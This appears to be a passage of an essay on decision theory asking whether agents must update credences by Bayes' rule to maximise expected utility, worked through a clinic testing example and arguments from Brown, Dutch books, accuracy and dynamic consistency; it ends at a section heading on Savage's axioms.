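# Do agents need explicit probability updating to maximise expected utility?

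## What the question asks, and one example to test answers on

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. An agent is anything that chooses, which in most of the literature means a person but can also mean an animal, a firm or a computer program. In the orthodox theory, a rational agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, revises them when evidence arrives, and then picks the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the average of how good its possible results are, weighted by their probabilities.

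Many agents choose well without appearing to calculate probabilities or expected utilities. A nurse who follows a printed chart does no multiplication, yet an observer may be able to describe her choices as those of somebody who had weighed the odds. *Decision Theory*, a survey chapter by Thoma, states the traditional requirement that agents should maximise their expected utility, "or act as if they did". Maximising involves doing the calculation, while acting as if one did only requires choices that match its result. The question is how much of the calculation an agent has to perform itself, and how much is an outsider's description of what it does.

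Thoma also distinguishes two easily confused uses of the theory. An agent can use it to decide what to do, and someone else can use it afterwards to judge whether the act was rational. An act can be judged rational even if the agent never thought about expected utility. The theory could even be a good standard for judging acts but a bad guide for choosing them, if most people estimate expected utilities badly and do better with rules of thumb.

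### Acts, states and utilities

A decision problem has three ingredients. Acts are the things the agent can do. States are the facts outside its control that bear on the result. Outcomes are what an act and a state produce together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the case of a walker who wonders whether to take an umbrella. Rain has probability 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella to carry has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and walking dry and unencumbered has 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. In general, for an act a and states s,

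EU(a) = Σ P(s) · U(a, s), summed over all the states,

where P(s) is the probability of the state and U(a, s) the utility of the outcome that a produces in it.

Utility is a number for how much the agent prefers an outcome, and the gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order. If the three utilities in the umbrella case are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their ranking, but leaving the umbrella becomes the better choice, with an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it. The usual way to measure the gaps is with lotteries, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between a sure holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale. The scale's zero point and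 unit are arbitrary, like those of a thermometer, so one can equally well count losses and minimise them.

### The clinic

A clinic sees patients with a certain set of symptoms, and one in five of them has a disease. A test comes out positive for 90% of the sick and for 10% of the healthy. The clinic can either treat a patient or withhold treatment. Leaving a sick patient untreated loses 10 units of utility, treating a healthy one loses 2, and the other two combinations lose none. On the lottery measure, treating a healthy patient is as bad as a one-in-five chance of leaving a sick one untreated.

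Before the test, a physician who knows these figures has a credence of 0.2 that the next patient is sick. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and a credence held before the evidence comes in is a prior. Imagine a thousand such patients. Two hundred are sick, and 180 of those test positive. Eight hundred are healthy, and 80 of those test positive too. So 260 people have a positive result and 180 of them are sick, which makes the probability of disease after a positive result 180/260, or 0.692. Of the 740 with a negative result only 20 are sick, which gives 0.027. These are the posteriors. Bayes' rule puts the same arithmetic in one line:

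P(sick | positive) = P(sick) · P(positive | sick) / P(positive) = 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.26 = 0.692.

Replacing the prior with the posterior is called conditionalisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two main steps. The first sets the credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, and the second multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. The scaling preserves ratios. Before the physician saw the slip, a sick patient with a positive result was 2.25 times as probable as a healthy patient with a positive result, and the ratio is the same afterwards. The entry requires only that credences change "as if" one had followed this procedure, and notes that other procedures could have the same effect. So on this statement, even the norm of updating constrains the resulting credences, not how an agent reaches them.

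If the physician's posterior probability of disease is p, treating has an expected loss of 2(1 − p) and withholding treatment has one of 10p. The two are equal at p = 1/6, and above that she should treat. This threshold follows from a general formula in medicine. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derived threshold probabilities for testing and treating, and *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the treatment threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone with the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone without it. With B = 10 and H = 2, the formula gives 1/6. The 2018 paper points out that the formula holds only if the probabilities and the utilities are independent of each other. For a condition such as a recurrent blood clot, where the event that treatment should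 prevent also defines the disease, the formula counts the same thing twice. This problem does not arise in the clinic example, because the disease is either present or absent and the losses are fixed.

The prior of 0.2 is slightly above the threshold of 1/6, so without a test the physician should treat everybody. The test is worth having because a negative result puts the patient well below the threshold and so changes the decision, while a positive one puts her well above it. According to a text from the National Academies Press, a test is useful on the threshold model only if its result can move the probability across the threshold. The text describes an exercise test after which the probability of disease is 0.98 or 0.76, depending on the result. With a threshold of 1/6, the physician would treat the patient after either result, so that test would not be useful.

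### The same answer without a posterior

The clinic can also solve its problem by comparing policies. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation, so two test results and two acts give four policies. The clinic can calculate the expected loss of each before seeing any patients, using only the prior and the test's reliability.

| Policy | Loss from untreated sick patients | Loss from treated healthy patients | Expected loss per patient |
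|---|---|---|---|
| Treat always | 0 | 0.80 × 2 = 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Treat never | 0.20 × 10 = 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Treat only if positive | 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 | 0.08 × 2 = 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Treat only if negative | 0.18 × 10 = 1.80 | 0.72 × 2 = 1.44 | 3.24 |

Treating only after a positive result has the highest expected utility by a wide margin. The physician who updated and compared her posterior with the threshold arrived at the same rule. This agreement doesn't depend on the particular numbers, as a few lines of algebra show.

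Write π for a policy and π(o) for the act it assigns to observation o. The policy's expected utility is a sum over every combination of a state and an observation:

EU(π) = Σ P(s) · P(o | s) · U(π(o), s), summed over all states s and observations o.

The product P(s) · P(o | s) is the probability that s and o occur together. One can split that same probability the other way round, as P(o) · P(s | o). Substituting this and collecting the terms that share an observation gives

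The expected utility of a policy π is EU(π) = Σ P(o) · [ Σ P(s | o) · U(π(o), s) ], where the outer sum is over observations o and the inner sum is over states s.

The expression in square brackets is the prescribed act's expected utility under the posterior. A policy's expected utility is therefore the sum, over observations, of each observation's probability times the expected utility of the prescribed act given that observation. Changing the act for one observation changes only that observation's term. So the best policy picks the best act for each observation, as does an agent that waits, conditionalises and then maximises. In the clinic, treating after a positive result has an expected loss of 0.308 × 2 = 0.615, and withholding treatment after a negative result has an expected loss of 0.270. Weighted by the probabilities of the two results, 0.26 and 0.74, these losses add up to 0.36.

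The planner can choose the best act without computing the posterior. For a positive result, it compares 0.18 × 10 = 1.8 for withholding with 0.08 × 2 = 0.16 for treating. Dividing both figures by 0.26, the probability of a positive result, would turn them into expectations under the posterior but would not change which is smaller. Observations with probability zero add nothing to the sum, so an optimal policy can assign any act to them. Planning in advance therefore does not constrain how the agent responds to something it had ruled out.

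The algebra also assumes that the planner and the later chooser share the same prior and utilities. The outcome after a positive result must depend only on the patient's state and the act prescribed for that result, not on what the policy would have prescribed after a negative one. The policy must not affect who is sick either. If somebody could inspect the policy in advance and react to it, the terms would no longer be separate and the two methods could prescribe different acts.

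### Three claims about an agent

Three hypothetical clinics treat every patient who tests positive and no one else. In the first, a computer stores the prior, calculates the posterior from each result and compares expected losses. In the second, a nurse follows a card that reads "positive: treat; negative: send home". The third has the same card and a cabinet of a thousand old case files, sorted by test result, which the nurse never opens. Patients would see no difference between the clinics, but the clinics differ in what information they store and whether they use it to calculate probabilities.

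All three behave as if they held certain probabilities. An as-if probability is one that an observer attributes to an agent because it fits the agent's choices. More than one probability can fit the same choices. Given the test's reliability and the costs, treating only after a positive result is the best policy for any prior between 1/46 and 9/14 (about 2% to 64%), so an observer could not pick out 0.2 from the nurse's behaviour. A richer set of choices would narrow the range, and Savage's 1954 theorem gives conditions under which preferences determine a single probability function.

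A more troubling looseness appears if the observer may also choose what the agent believes about the test. No prior makes "treat only if negative" the best policy if the test works as described, but it is an excellent policy for someone who thinks the laboratory has swapped its labels. Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, discuss this as a standing problem in the study of perception, where some probabilistic model can account for almost any behaviour. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* is blunter about neuroscientists who claim only that the brain acts as if it were Bayesian, and calls that formula "an abdication" instead of an explanation. This seems fair as a complaint about mechanism. It has less force against someone who wants only to predict or judge choices, because the nurse's policy is the best one for a prior of 0.2 whatever goes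 on in her head.

The cabinet adds encoded probability, which is probability information that someone can recover from an agent's internal state or policy, whether or not the agent computes with it. The folders in the drawer of positive results show that 180 of 260 patients are sick, but the nurse doesn't use this information. Encoding is easy to achieve if there are no further conditions. Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024) note in *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* that probability information is already present at the retina, since an outsider can always apply Bayes' rule to the signals there. They don't count this as the brain representing a probability, which they say requires a mapping from neural activity to probability distributions, and later computations that obey the rules of probability under that mapping.

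Only the clinic with the computer meets a condition like that one. An explicit probability is one that the agent itself stores, revises and uses to compute its choice. The two clinics respond differently when the task changes. Suppose the drug turns out to be dangerous, so the loss from treating a healthy patient rises from 2 to 30. The threshold rises to 30/40, or 0.75, and 0.692 no longer reaches it. Once somebody enters the new loss, the computer withholds treatment from everyone, with no new data about patients, while the nurse keeps treating those who test positive until she gets a new card. Lippl and colleagues include this kind of transfer in their definition, which says that a probabilistic representation should make new tasks easier to learn than they would be without it. But a bigger card with a row for every possible loss would also let the nurse adapt, so success on a handful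 of new tasks is evidence of explicit probabilities but not proof.

Researchers can also distinguish the three claims in real systems. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies language models on a task with a known Bayesian solution. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user wanted, so it can gradually infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. An earlier team had trained one version of the model on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian calculation and another on the flights that users actually preferred. The Bayes-trained version agreed with the exact calculation 84% of the time and the other version 69%, where guessing would give 33%.

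That is the as-if level. Tsvilodub and colleagues then fitted simple statistical decoders to the models' internal activity and recovered beliefs about the user from both versions, though more accurately from the Bayes-trained one. They also overwrote the internal belief with a different one and checked whether the recommendation changed or stayed the same as the new belief implied. Balanced accuracy was 0.77 for the Bayes-trained model and 0.52, close to chance, for the other version. Yet when they put the beliefs decoded from that other version into the expected-utility formula themselves, agreement with the Bayesian answer rose from 69% to 78%. Much like the cabinet, it had information about the user that its own recommendations left partly unused. Even for the Bayes-trained model, the evidence that it uses its beliefs is partial. Edits at a single point did nothing, and the team had to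 alter eight layers of the network across about thirty consecutive words and symbols to change its recommendations.

### Whose probabilities?

We have not yet specified whose probability the 0.2 is. The formula for expected utility needs a probability function, but the mathematics doesn't determine which one to use. The encyclopedia entry on expected utility lists three candidates: the agent's own degrees of belief, objective chances, and the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. If somebody else designed the agent, another candidate is the distribution of cases that the designer had in mind.

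These can lead to different verdicts on the same conduct. Suppose a health ministry prints one card for all its clinics, based on the national share of patients with these symptoms who have the disease, which is 20%. In one remote district the share is only 1%. A physician has just arrived there from a specialist hospital, where most such patients had the disease, and her credence that a patient with these symptoms has it is 0.7. All three parties agree about the test and the costs.

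| Whose distribution | Probability of disease | Expected loss: treat always | Treat never | Treat only if positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The physician's prior | 0.70 | **0.60** | 7.00 | 0.76 |
| The ministry's national figure | 0.20 | 1.60 | 2.00 | **0.36** |
| The true frequency in the district | 0.01 | 1.98 | **0.10** | 0.21 |

Each row has a different best policy, shown in bold. The table omits treating only after a negative result because that is never best. By her own credences, the physician maximises expected utility by treating everyone. This holds even if she conditionalises perfectly on every test result, because a negative result lowers her credence only to 0.206, which is still above 1/6. Measured by the district's true frequency, she loses 1.98 per patient, more than nine times as much as a nurse who follows the ministry's card without knowing Bayes' theorem. If the physician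 later learns who was really sick, that evidence will lower her credence, but too late for her first patients.

Subjective Bayesians, who permit any prior that obeys the laws of probability, would say she has done nothing irrational. Objective Bayesians want further constraints on priors, such as treating possibilities equally when there is no reason to favour one, so they might object to the 0.7. Both would agree that she is using probabilities. Lippl and colleagues make the same point against researchers who test for probabilistic representation by asking whether an animal's assumptions match the true frequencies. Statisticians often work with wrong models, and those models are still considered probabilistic.

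The claim that an agent maximises expected utility is therefore incomplete until the probability distribution is specified. From here on, an agent is Bayes-optimal under a stated prior if it has the highest expected utility under that prior, counted from its first choice onward. The physician is Bayes-optimal under her own prior but far from optimal under the district's. The ministry's card is Bayes-optimal under a prior that the card does not contain.

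### Five answers

On the Bayesian answer, a physician who sees a positive result must raise her credence from 0.2 to 0.692, and any other credence makes her irrational even when her treatment happens to be right. A rival tradition denies that she needs any such number in her head. On that view, rationality governs the pattern of her choices, and the probabilities are a theorist's way of summarising that pattern. Others say she should compare the four policies once, before the first test, and then follow the best one, so that she plans with a prior but never revises it.

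Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which acts work best, can do without the prior as well. The agent treats some patients and not others, keeps a running score for each act after each result, and gradually shifts towards the acts that have led to the smallest losses. The remaining answer replaces the goal of maximising expected utility. Someone who cannot say whether 1% or 70% of the patients are sick might refuse to average over the possibilities and instead look for the policy whose worst case is least bad.

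## The case that rational agents must update by Bayes' rule

Suppose the clinic's physician is too cautious to raise her credence from 0.2 to 0.692 in one step. She plans to adopt a credence of 0.5 after any positive result and to follow Bayes' rule after any negative one. A credence of 0.5 is still well above the treatment threshold of 1/6, so she treats the same patients as a colleague who conditionalises, and it is not obvious what is wrong with adopting 0.5.

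Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, reviews the main arguments for conditionalising. He calls them teleological because each justifies conditionalising by some good it secures, either useful acts or accurate credences. He also distinguishes three things the norm might govern: the credence an agent actually adopts, the plan she endorses before the evidence arrives, and the response she is disposed to give. The arguments apply first to plans and dispositions, and extend to her actual credence only with further premises, for instance that she was required to make a plan and then to carry it out.

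### Better decisions by the agent's own lights

Brown (1976) gives the argument that bears most directly on expected utility in *Conditionalization and Expected Utility*. In this argument, an agent chooses among updating rules before any evidence has arrived. An updating rule assigns a new set of credences to each thing she might learn. Once she has learned it, she will pick the act with the highest expected utility under those new credences. She can therefore use her present credences to rank the rules by the acts they would lead her to choose.

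Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, sets out the proof in three steps. The agent's prior c gives a probability c(w) to each possible world w, where a world settles every relevant fact. The things she might learn form a partition, so exactly one is true. U(a, w) is the utility of act a in world w. The utility of an updating rule in a world is the utility there of the act the rule would lead her to choose.

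1. Take one thing she might learn, E. Let a be the act that a conditionaliser would choose after learning it, and b the act that some rival rule would lead to. By definition, a has the highest expected utility under the conditional credences, so Σ c(w | E) · U(a, w) ≥ Σ c(w | E) · U(b, w), where both sums run over the worlds in E.
2. For those worlds, c(w | E) equals c(w)/c(E). Multiplying both sides by c(E) gives Σ c(w) · U(a, w) ≥ Σ c(w) · U(b, w). The comparison now uses only the prior.
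3. The same inequality holds for everything else she might learn. Add the inequalities up. Because of the partition, each world appears exactly once, so the left side becomes the prior expected utility of conditionalising and the right side that of the rival rule.

This is close to the algebra that showed that planning and updating agree in the clinic example. Brown adds the link from credences to acts, which turns a result about policies into one about rules for updating credences.

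The inequality is weak, and in the clinic the cautious physician loses 0.36 per patient, exactly as a conditionaliser does. But in a 2019 statement of the theorem, Pettigrew adds that every rival rule with a single response to each piece of evidence does strictly worse in some decision problem. The cautious physician does worse, for example, if the loss from treating a healthy patient rises from 2 to 15, which raises the threshold to 15/25, or 0.6. A conditionaliser still treats those who test positive and expects to lose 0.08 × 15 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.40 per patient. The cautious physician now sends everyone home and expects to lose 2.00. Both figures are calculated from the prior of 0.2 that the two physicians share, so her rule is worse even by her own prior.

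The theorem has demanding premises about evidence. The agent must learn something with certainty, she must have had a prior opinion about it, and the things she might learn must form a partition. Suppose the laboratory telephones with positive results and otherwise stays silent. The physician then learns either "positive" or nothing, and these do not form a partition, because learning nothing rules nothing out. If she conditionalises only on what people tell her, she stays at 0.2 for every patient without a call. Under the original losses she treats them all and loses 1.60 per patient. A physician who conditionalises on the fact that no call came drops to 0.027 and loses only 0.36 per patient. Silence is evidence too, but she can use it only if she knows how her evidence reaches her. Pettigrew lists several philosophers who deny that evidence always forms a partition, but he thinks all of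 them would accept that it does in simple cases, such as reading a digital scale.

*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) points out that the argument also relies on an account of an updating rule's utility. On Brown's account, a rule is exactly as good as the act it produces. This leaves out the time it takes to calculate and any benefit to patients from a doctor who feels confident.

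Good's theorem of 1967 uses the same sum to show why evidence is worth having. An agent without the test must choose one act for all patients. With the test she can choose separately for each result, and she can always fall back on the single act. In symbols,

Σ c(E) · [highest EU(a | E)] ≥ highest EU(a),

where the sum runs over the possible results and "highest" means the highest value that any act a achieves. Free evidence therefore never lowers the expected utility of an agent who will conditionalise on it, and it raises it if some result with positive probability would make a different act strictly better. In the clinic the expected loss falls from 1.60 to 0.36, so the physician should be willing to pay up to 1.24 units per patient for the test. If the same acts are open to her whatever the result, Good's theorem follows from Brown's, because ignoring the evidence amounts to a rule of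 keeping the prior.

Agents who will respond badly to evidence have no such guarantee. Suppose a physician foresees that positive results will reassure her and lower her credence to 0.1. After the test she would treat nobody and lose 2.00 per patient, compared with 1.60 without it. She should accept a loss of up to 0.40 per patient to avoid seeing the result.

Brown and Good both place constraints on plans for revising credences, and they judge each plan by the acts that follow from it. Both assume that the agent has a prior, since they use that prior to judge the plans.

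### A sure loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together lose her money whatever happens. In a diachronic Dutch book, some bets are made before the evidence arrives and some after. David Lewis devised the argument that anyone who plans to violate conditionalisation is vulnerable to one, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. The argument assumes that the agent values money in proportion to its amount and will trade at any price her credences make fair.

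A bookmaker who knows the cautious physician's plan can make three trades with her. Before the test, he sells her a ticket for 180 that pays 260 if the patient is sick, with her money back if the result is negative. She considers this fair because her prior credence that the patient is sick, given a positive result, is 180/260, or about 0.692. He also sells her a ticket for 13 that pays 50 if the result is positive, which is fair at her probability of 0.26. If the result is positive, he then offers her 130 for a ticket that pays him 260 if the patient is sick, which is fair at her new credence of 0.5.

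| Trade | Positive, sick | Positive, healthy | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the refundable ticket for 180 | +80 | −180 | 0 |
| Buys the ticket on a positive result for 13 | +37 | +37 | −13 |
| After a positive result, sells a ticket for 130 | −130 | +130 | 0 |
| Total | **−13** | **−13** | **−13** |

She loses 13 in every case, even though the bookmaker knew no more about the patient than she did. If she had planned a credence above 0.692, the bookmaker would have reversed the trades on sickness. A conditionaliser would have asked 180 in the last trade and ended up 37 ahead after a positive result and 13 behind after a negative one, which is a fair gamble at her prior. Pettigrew states the general result that an agent whose plan fixes one response to each piece of evidence is open to a sure loss if she does not conditionalise, but not if she does.

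Safety from sure loss does not depend on having accurate beliefs. Suppose a physician assigns a prior of 0.7 to a patient being sick, in a district where only 1% of such patients are. She is safe from Dutch books as long as she conditionalises, but she will lose a great deal by treating healthy people.

The argument constrains the combination of a prior and a plan for updating it. It needs the plan because the bookmaker must know in advance whether her credence will end up above or below 0.692. If she planned to conditionalise but moved to 0.5 out of confusion, he could not have chosen a first trade that guaranteed him a profit. The argument also assumes that she has credences and that they set her prices.

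### Accuracy

Greaves and Wallace (2006) left acts out of the matter altogether. They asked which updating rule an agent should expect to make her credences most accurate. The answer depends on how one measures accuracy, and the theorem requires a measure that is strictly proper, which means that every probability expects itself, and no other number, to score best. The Brier score, for example, penalises a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the patient is sick and 0 if she is healthy. By the physician's prior, 69.2% of patients with a positive result are sick, so she expects a credence of x in such patients to incur a penalty of

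0.692 · (1 − x)² + 0.308 · x².

At x = 0.5 this is 0.250, and at x = 0.692 it reaches its minimum of 0.213. Greaves and Wallace proved more generally that, under any strictly proper measure, conditionalising has strictly higher expected accuracy, calculated from the agent's prior, than any other rule. The cautious physician therefore has lower expected accuracy than if she conditionalised, even when all her treatments are correct.

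The argument depends heavily on strict propriety. Suppose we penalise a credence x by its distance from the truth, without squaring. The expected penalty after a positive result is then 0.692 · (1 − x) + 0.308 · x, which falls as x rises, so an agent who thinks disease is 69% likely would do best to report complete certainty. Defenders of the theorem take this as a good reason to reject the unsquared measure. A critic can answer that they have picked the measure that rewards the credences they already favoured.

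Greaves and Wallace make their comparison before the evidence arrives, so, like Brown's, it leaves open why an agent should stick to her plan afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* presents a version that addresses this. It weights accuracy by the prior, but only over the worlds in which the evidence is true. After a positive result, the physician would minimise 0.18 · (1 − x)² + 0.08 · x², which again gives x = 0.692. Leitgeb and Pettigrew had proposed an argument of this kind. Pettigrew later gave it up in response to criticism from Dmitri Gallow, but returned to it in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023).

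Gallow objects that the weights 0.18 and 0.08 do not sum to 1, so the usual justifications for maximising expected utility do not cover the truncated sum. Pettigrew replies by adapting work by Peterson and Easwaran, who derived the ordinary rule from conditions on how an agent forms preferences out of her credences and utilities. He restricts those conditions to the worlds compatible with the evidence, so that she must, for example, prefer an option that is better in every such world. The restricted conditions lead to the truncated sum. Gallow also asks why someone who cares only about accuracy should disregard the excluded worlds, since that looks like a separate duty to respect evidence. Pettigrew answers that such a person cares how accurate her credences actually are, and she learns from her evidence which worlds are not the actual one. That seems right to me as an account of the motive,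 but it assumes that evidence is certain, as Brown's premises do.

This argument applies directly to credences. It also depends more obviously than the other arguments on the agent having credences, because without them there is nothing to score.

### Preferences that survive the evidence

Economists usually begin with preferences and derive probabilities from them. The key axiom is dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to carry out the plan she earlier judged best. Suppose that before the test a physician prefers treating patients who test positive to sending them home, with her response to negative results held fixed. If she is dynamically consistent, she will still prefer to treat when a positive result arrives.

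In *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, Epstein and Le Breton (1993) proved that dynamic consistency requires updating by Bayes' rule. They kept all of Savage's axioms for rational preference except the sure-thing principle, under which a preference between two acts should not depend on states where both give the same result. If an agent satisfies the remaining axioms and is dynamically consistent, her beliefs must be probabilities and she must revise them by conditionalising.

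The reason is easiest to see for an agent who maximises expected utility both before and after the evidence. Before the test, her preference between two plans that differ only after a positive result depends on her probabilities that the patient is sick and tests positive (0.18) and that the patient is healthy and tests positive (0.08). After the result, it depends on her new credences. The two rankings agree for every possible pair of acts only if the new credences are in the same ratio, 2.25 to 1. Since they must also sum to 1, they must be 0.692 and 0.308. The cautious physician's new credences are in a different ratio, and when treating a healthy patient carries a loss of 15, her preference reverses. In the morning she ranks treating positive patients above sending everyone home, but in the afternoon she sends home a patient who has tested positive.

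This argument constrains the agent's preferences among acts, and a theorist then constructs probabilities that fit them. Unlike the other arguments, it does not presuppose that the agent has credences. Its conclusion is therefore modest, since it shows only that she chooses as if she had these probabilities. It also does not cover evidence to which the prior gave probability zero, which *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) calls a major drawback of the standard model.

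### Objections to conditionalisation

Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1990), in *Against conditionalization*, deny that sure losses show anything about how credences should change. Whatever her degrees of belief, an agent who can see by deductive logic that a package of bets loses in every case can turn it down. The cautious physician, shown the table above, would refuse to trade.

A good reply is that she can avoid the loss only by turning down a bet that her own credences make fair, so she no longer acts on them. The argument also doesn't need a bookmaker. Before the test, she values a ticket on sickness at 180 if the result is positive, but after a positive result she values the same ticket at 130. By Brown's theorem, there is a decision in which this discrepancy leaves her worse off, whether or not anyone exploits it. Still, I think Bacchus and colleagues are right that the Dutch book on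 its own shows less than its vividness suggests.

An agent who knows that she will not conditionalise may take precautions. Epstein, Noor and Sandroni, in *Non-Bayesian updating*, give axioms for an agent who puts too much weight on her prior or on new data and who anticipates this when she plans. If the cautious physician foresaw the last trade, she would decline the first one. She might also hand patients who test positive to a nurse with a card. But by taking such precautions she concedes the Bayesian's point, since she takes them because she now expects conditionalising to serve her better.

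Morgan raises a different objection in *Probability, Rational Belief, and Belief Change*, which is that conditionalising on a proposition gives it probability 1, and no later conditionalisation can lower it. An agent who updates only in this way can never change her mind about anything she has accepted as evidence. If the physician conditionalises on the patient's blood having tested positive, and the laboratory then rings to say that it mixed up two samples, she cannot become less certain of the positive result. She could have conditionalised on the weaker claim that the slip reads "positive", but she might be wrong about that too if she misread the slip.

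Richard Jeffrey's generalisation of Bayes' rule deals with part of this by allowing evidence to shift probabilities without making anything certain. Suppose the slip is smudged and the physician is 80% confident that it reads "positive". Her new credence is the average of the two posteriors, weighted by that confidence: 0.8 × 0.692 + 0.2 × 0.027 = 0.559. If the laboratory rings, she can revise the 80%. But the rule doesn't specify where the 80% should come from, so part of her response to the evidence happens before any rule applies.

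Later axiomatic work shows how heavily the case for Bayes' rule depends on dynamic consistency. Dominiak and colleagues describe an agent who adopts whichever belief is closest to her prior among those that respect the evidence, using a measure of distance that she chooses. Some measures lead to Bayes' rule. With ordinary straight-line distance, she instead divides the probability of the excluded states equally among the remaining ones. In the clinic, a positive result excludes states with a total probability of 0.74, so "sick" gets 0.18 + 0.37 = 0.55 and "healthy" gets 0.08 + 0.37 = 0.45. An agent with these credences resembles the cautious physician. She maximises expected utility at every moment and never believes anything that the evidence rules out, so the objection to her has to be that her earlier and later preferences conflict. Dominiak and colleagues prove that adding dynamic consistency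 to their axioms leaves only Bayes' rule, for events with positive prior probability.

Departing from an earlier plan might sometimes be acceptable. Suppose the newcomer to the remote district is certain that 70% of patients with these symptoms are sick, and then only two of her first twenty test positive. If she were right, the probability of exactly two positives would be about three in ten million. Conditionalising can't change her mind, because a probability of 1 stays at 1. In Ortoleva's hypothesis-testing model of 2012, which Dominiak and colleagues show to be equivalent to theirs, an agent follows Bayes' rule until she observes an event whose prior probability was below some threshold. She then discards the prior and picks a new one. Only a threshold of zero is compatible with dynamic consistency, so anyone who is prepared to abandon her model after a merely improbable event must sometimes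 depart from an earlier plan.

Bayesians usually respond that she should never have been certain of 70%. A prior spread over all the possible shares would have moved quickly towards the truth without a special rule. This response is convincing when the agent can list the possibilities in advance, as she can here. It is much less convincing for patterns that nobody had thought of, because no person or machine can write down a prior that covers every conceivable pattern.

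Pettigrew, himself a Bayesian, raises a problem for these arguments. Their standard versions assume that a plan allows exactly one response to each piece of evidence. Subjective Bayesians allow almost any prior, so it would be odd for them to forbid a plan that permits several responses without giving a reason. Suppose the physician's plan allows her a credence of either 0.5 or 0.8 after a positive result. Neither is the 0.692 that Bayes' rule requires, yet the bookmaker can no longer guarantee a profit. He sold her the refundable ticket at 180, expecting to buy it back for 130, but if her credence is 0.8 she will want 208 for it. If he buys the ticket first instead, he loses money in the same way if her credence is 0.5.

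The agent is safe from a Dutch book because each response her plan permits assigns probability 1 to the evidence, and her prior is a weighted average of the possible posteriors, with all weights positive. Nearly any posterior belongs to some plan that meets these conditions. Pettigrew concludes that, unless we assume a plan permits only one response to each piece of evidence, the Dutch book argument places almost no constraint on the credence an agent actually adopts, except that she must be certain of what she has learned.

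The expected-utility and accuracy arguments may do better, depending on how one scores a plan that leaves the response open. If one averages over the permitted responses, conditionalising again does best. After a positive result, an even split between 0.5 and 0.8 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.237, against 0.213 for 0.692. But one can also describe the possible worlds in more detail, so that each includes the credence the physician ends up with. Her prior doesn't assign probabilities to these more detailed worlds, so it has to be extended. On one extension, the patient is sick 80% of the time when the physician adopts 0.8 and half the time when she adopts 0.5. She is then treating her own leaning as a second test, and the permissive plan is optimal. Pettigrew sees no argument that rules out the detailed description, so he does not think that these arguments establish conditionalisation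 either. The extension is far-fetched for a physician whose hunches carry no information, and anyone willing to call it unreasonable can keep the Bayesian conclusion. That is harder for subjective Bayesians, who have agreed not to criticise priors.

### What the arguments assume about the agent

Even if all of these objections fail, the arguments rule out only the alternatives to conditionalisation as ways of revising credences, and an agent might have no credences to revise. The nurse who follows the card "positive: treat; negative: send home" has none, yet she loses 0.36 per patient, which is the best that anyone with the clinic's information can do. Brown ranks rules for changing a prior, and the nurse has no prior. She also has no betting prices for a bookmaker to exploit. If the ministry gave her a list of prices, they would have to be consistent with Bayes' rule to protect her from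 him, but somebody at the ministry could have worked them out for her. She has no accuracy score because she has no credences to assess. The dynamic consistency theorem does apply to her, and she satisfies its axiom as long as she follows the card.

A Bayesian can reply that the claim was only ever that an agent should revise its credences by Bayes' rule if it acts on them. The arguments for that claim are strong, given their premises about evidence, but they do not apply to the nurse, who follows a card instead. A Bayesian can also make the more ambitious reply that Brown's guarantee holds for every decision problem at once, including those for which the nurse has no card. This is a real advantage of having credences, but only one of convenience, because a longer card could give the same acts. An agent that faces only one decision problem gains nothing from it.

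Even an agent who has credences may not need to revise them to choose well. Pettigrew defends a truncated sum, which uses the old prior over only the cases that the evidence leaves open. Applied to treatments, it is the same comparison that the clinic's planner made. Gallow points out, and Pettigrew accepts, that this sum can disagree with the agent's current credences. Suppose the agent has seen the positive result but it has not sunk in, so her credence is still 0.2, and treating a healthy patient carries a loss of 15. By her current credences she should withhold treatment, but by the truncated sum she should treat, because the loss is 1.2 for treating and 1.8 for withholding. The sum gives the right answer without a posterior. One could object that excluding cases is already most of conditionalising, and that only the division by 0.26 is missing. Even so, the agent has to keep her prior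 and remember what she has seen, and she can do both without replacing 0.2 with 0.692.

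## The case that probabilities only describe an agent's choices

The nurse with the card has no credence to revise, and many economists would say that rationality does not require her to have one. On their view, expected-utility theory restricts which patterns of choice are rational but not how an agent produces them. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, calls this the behaviouristic reading, on which credences and utilities only represent an agent's preferences. Philosophers usually adopt the mentalistic reading, on which they are psychologically real.

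Two theorems make the behaviouristic reading attractive. An observer can use Savage's theorem to derive a probability from any sufficiently consistent set of preferences, and Wald's to derive one from a policy, as long as no other policy does at least as well in every state and better in some.

### Savage's axioms

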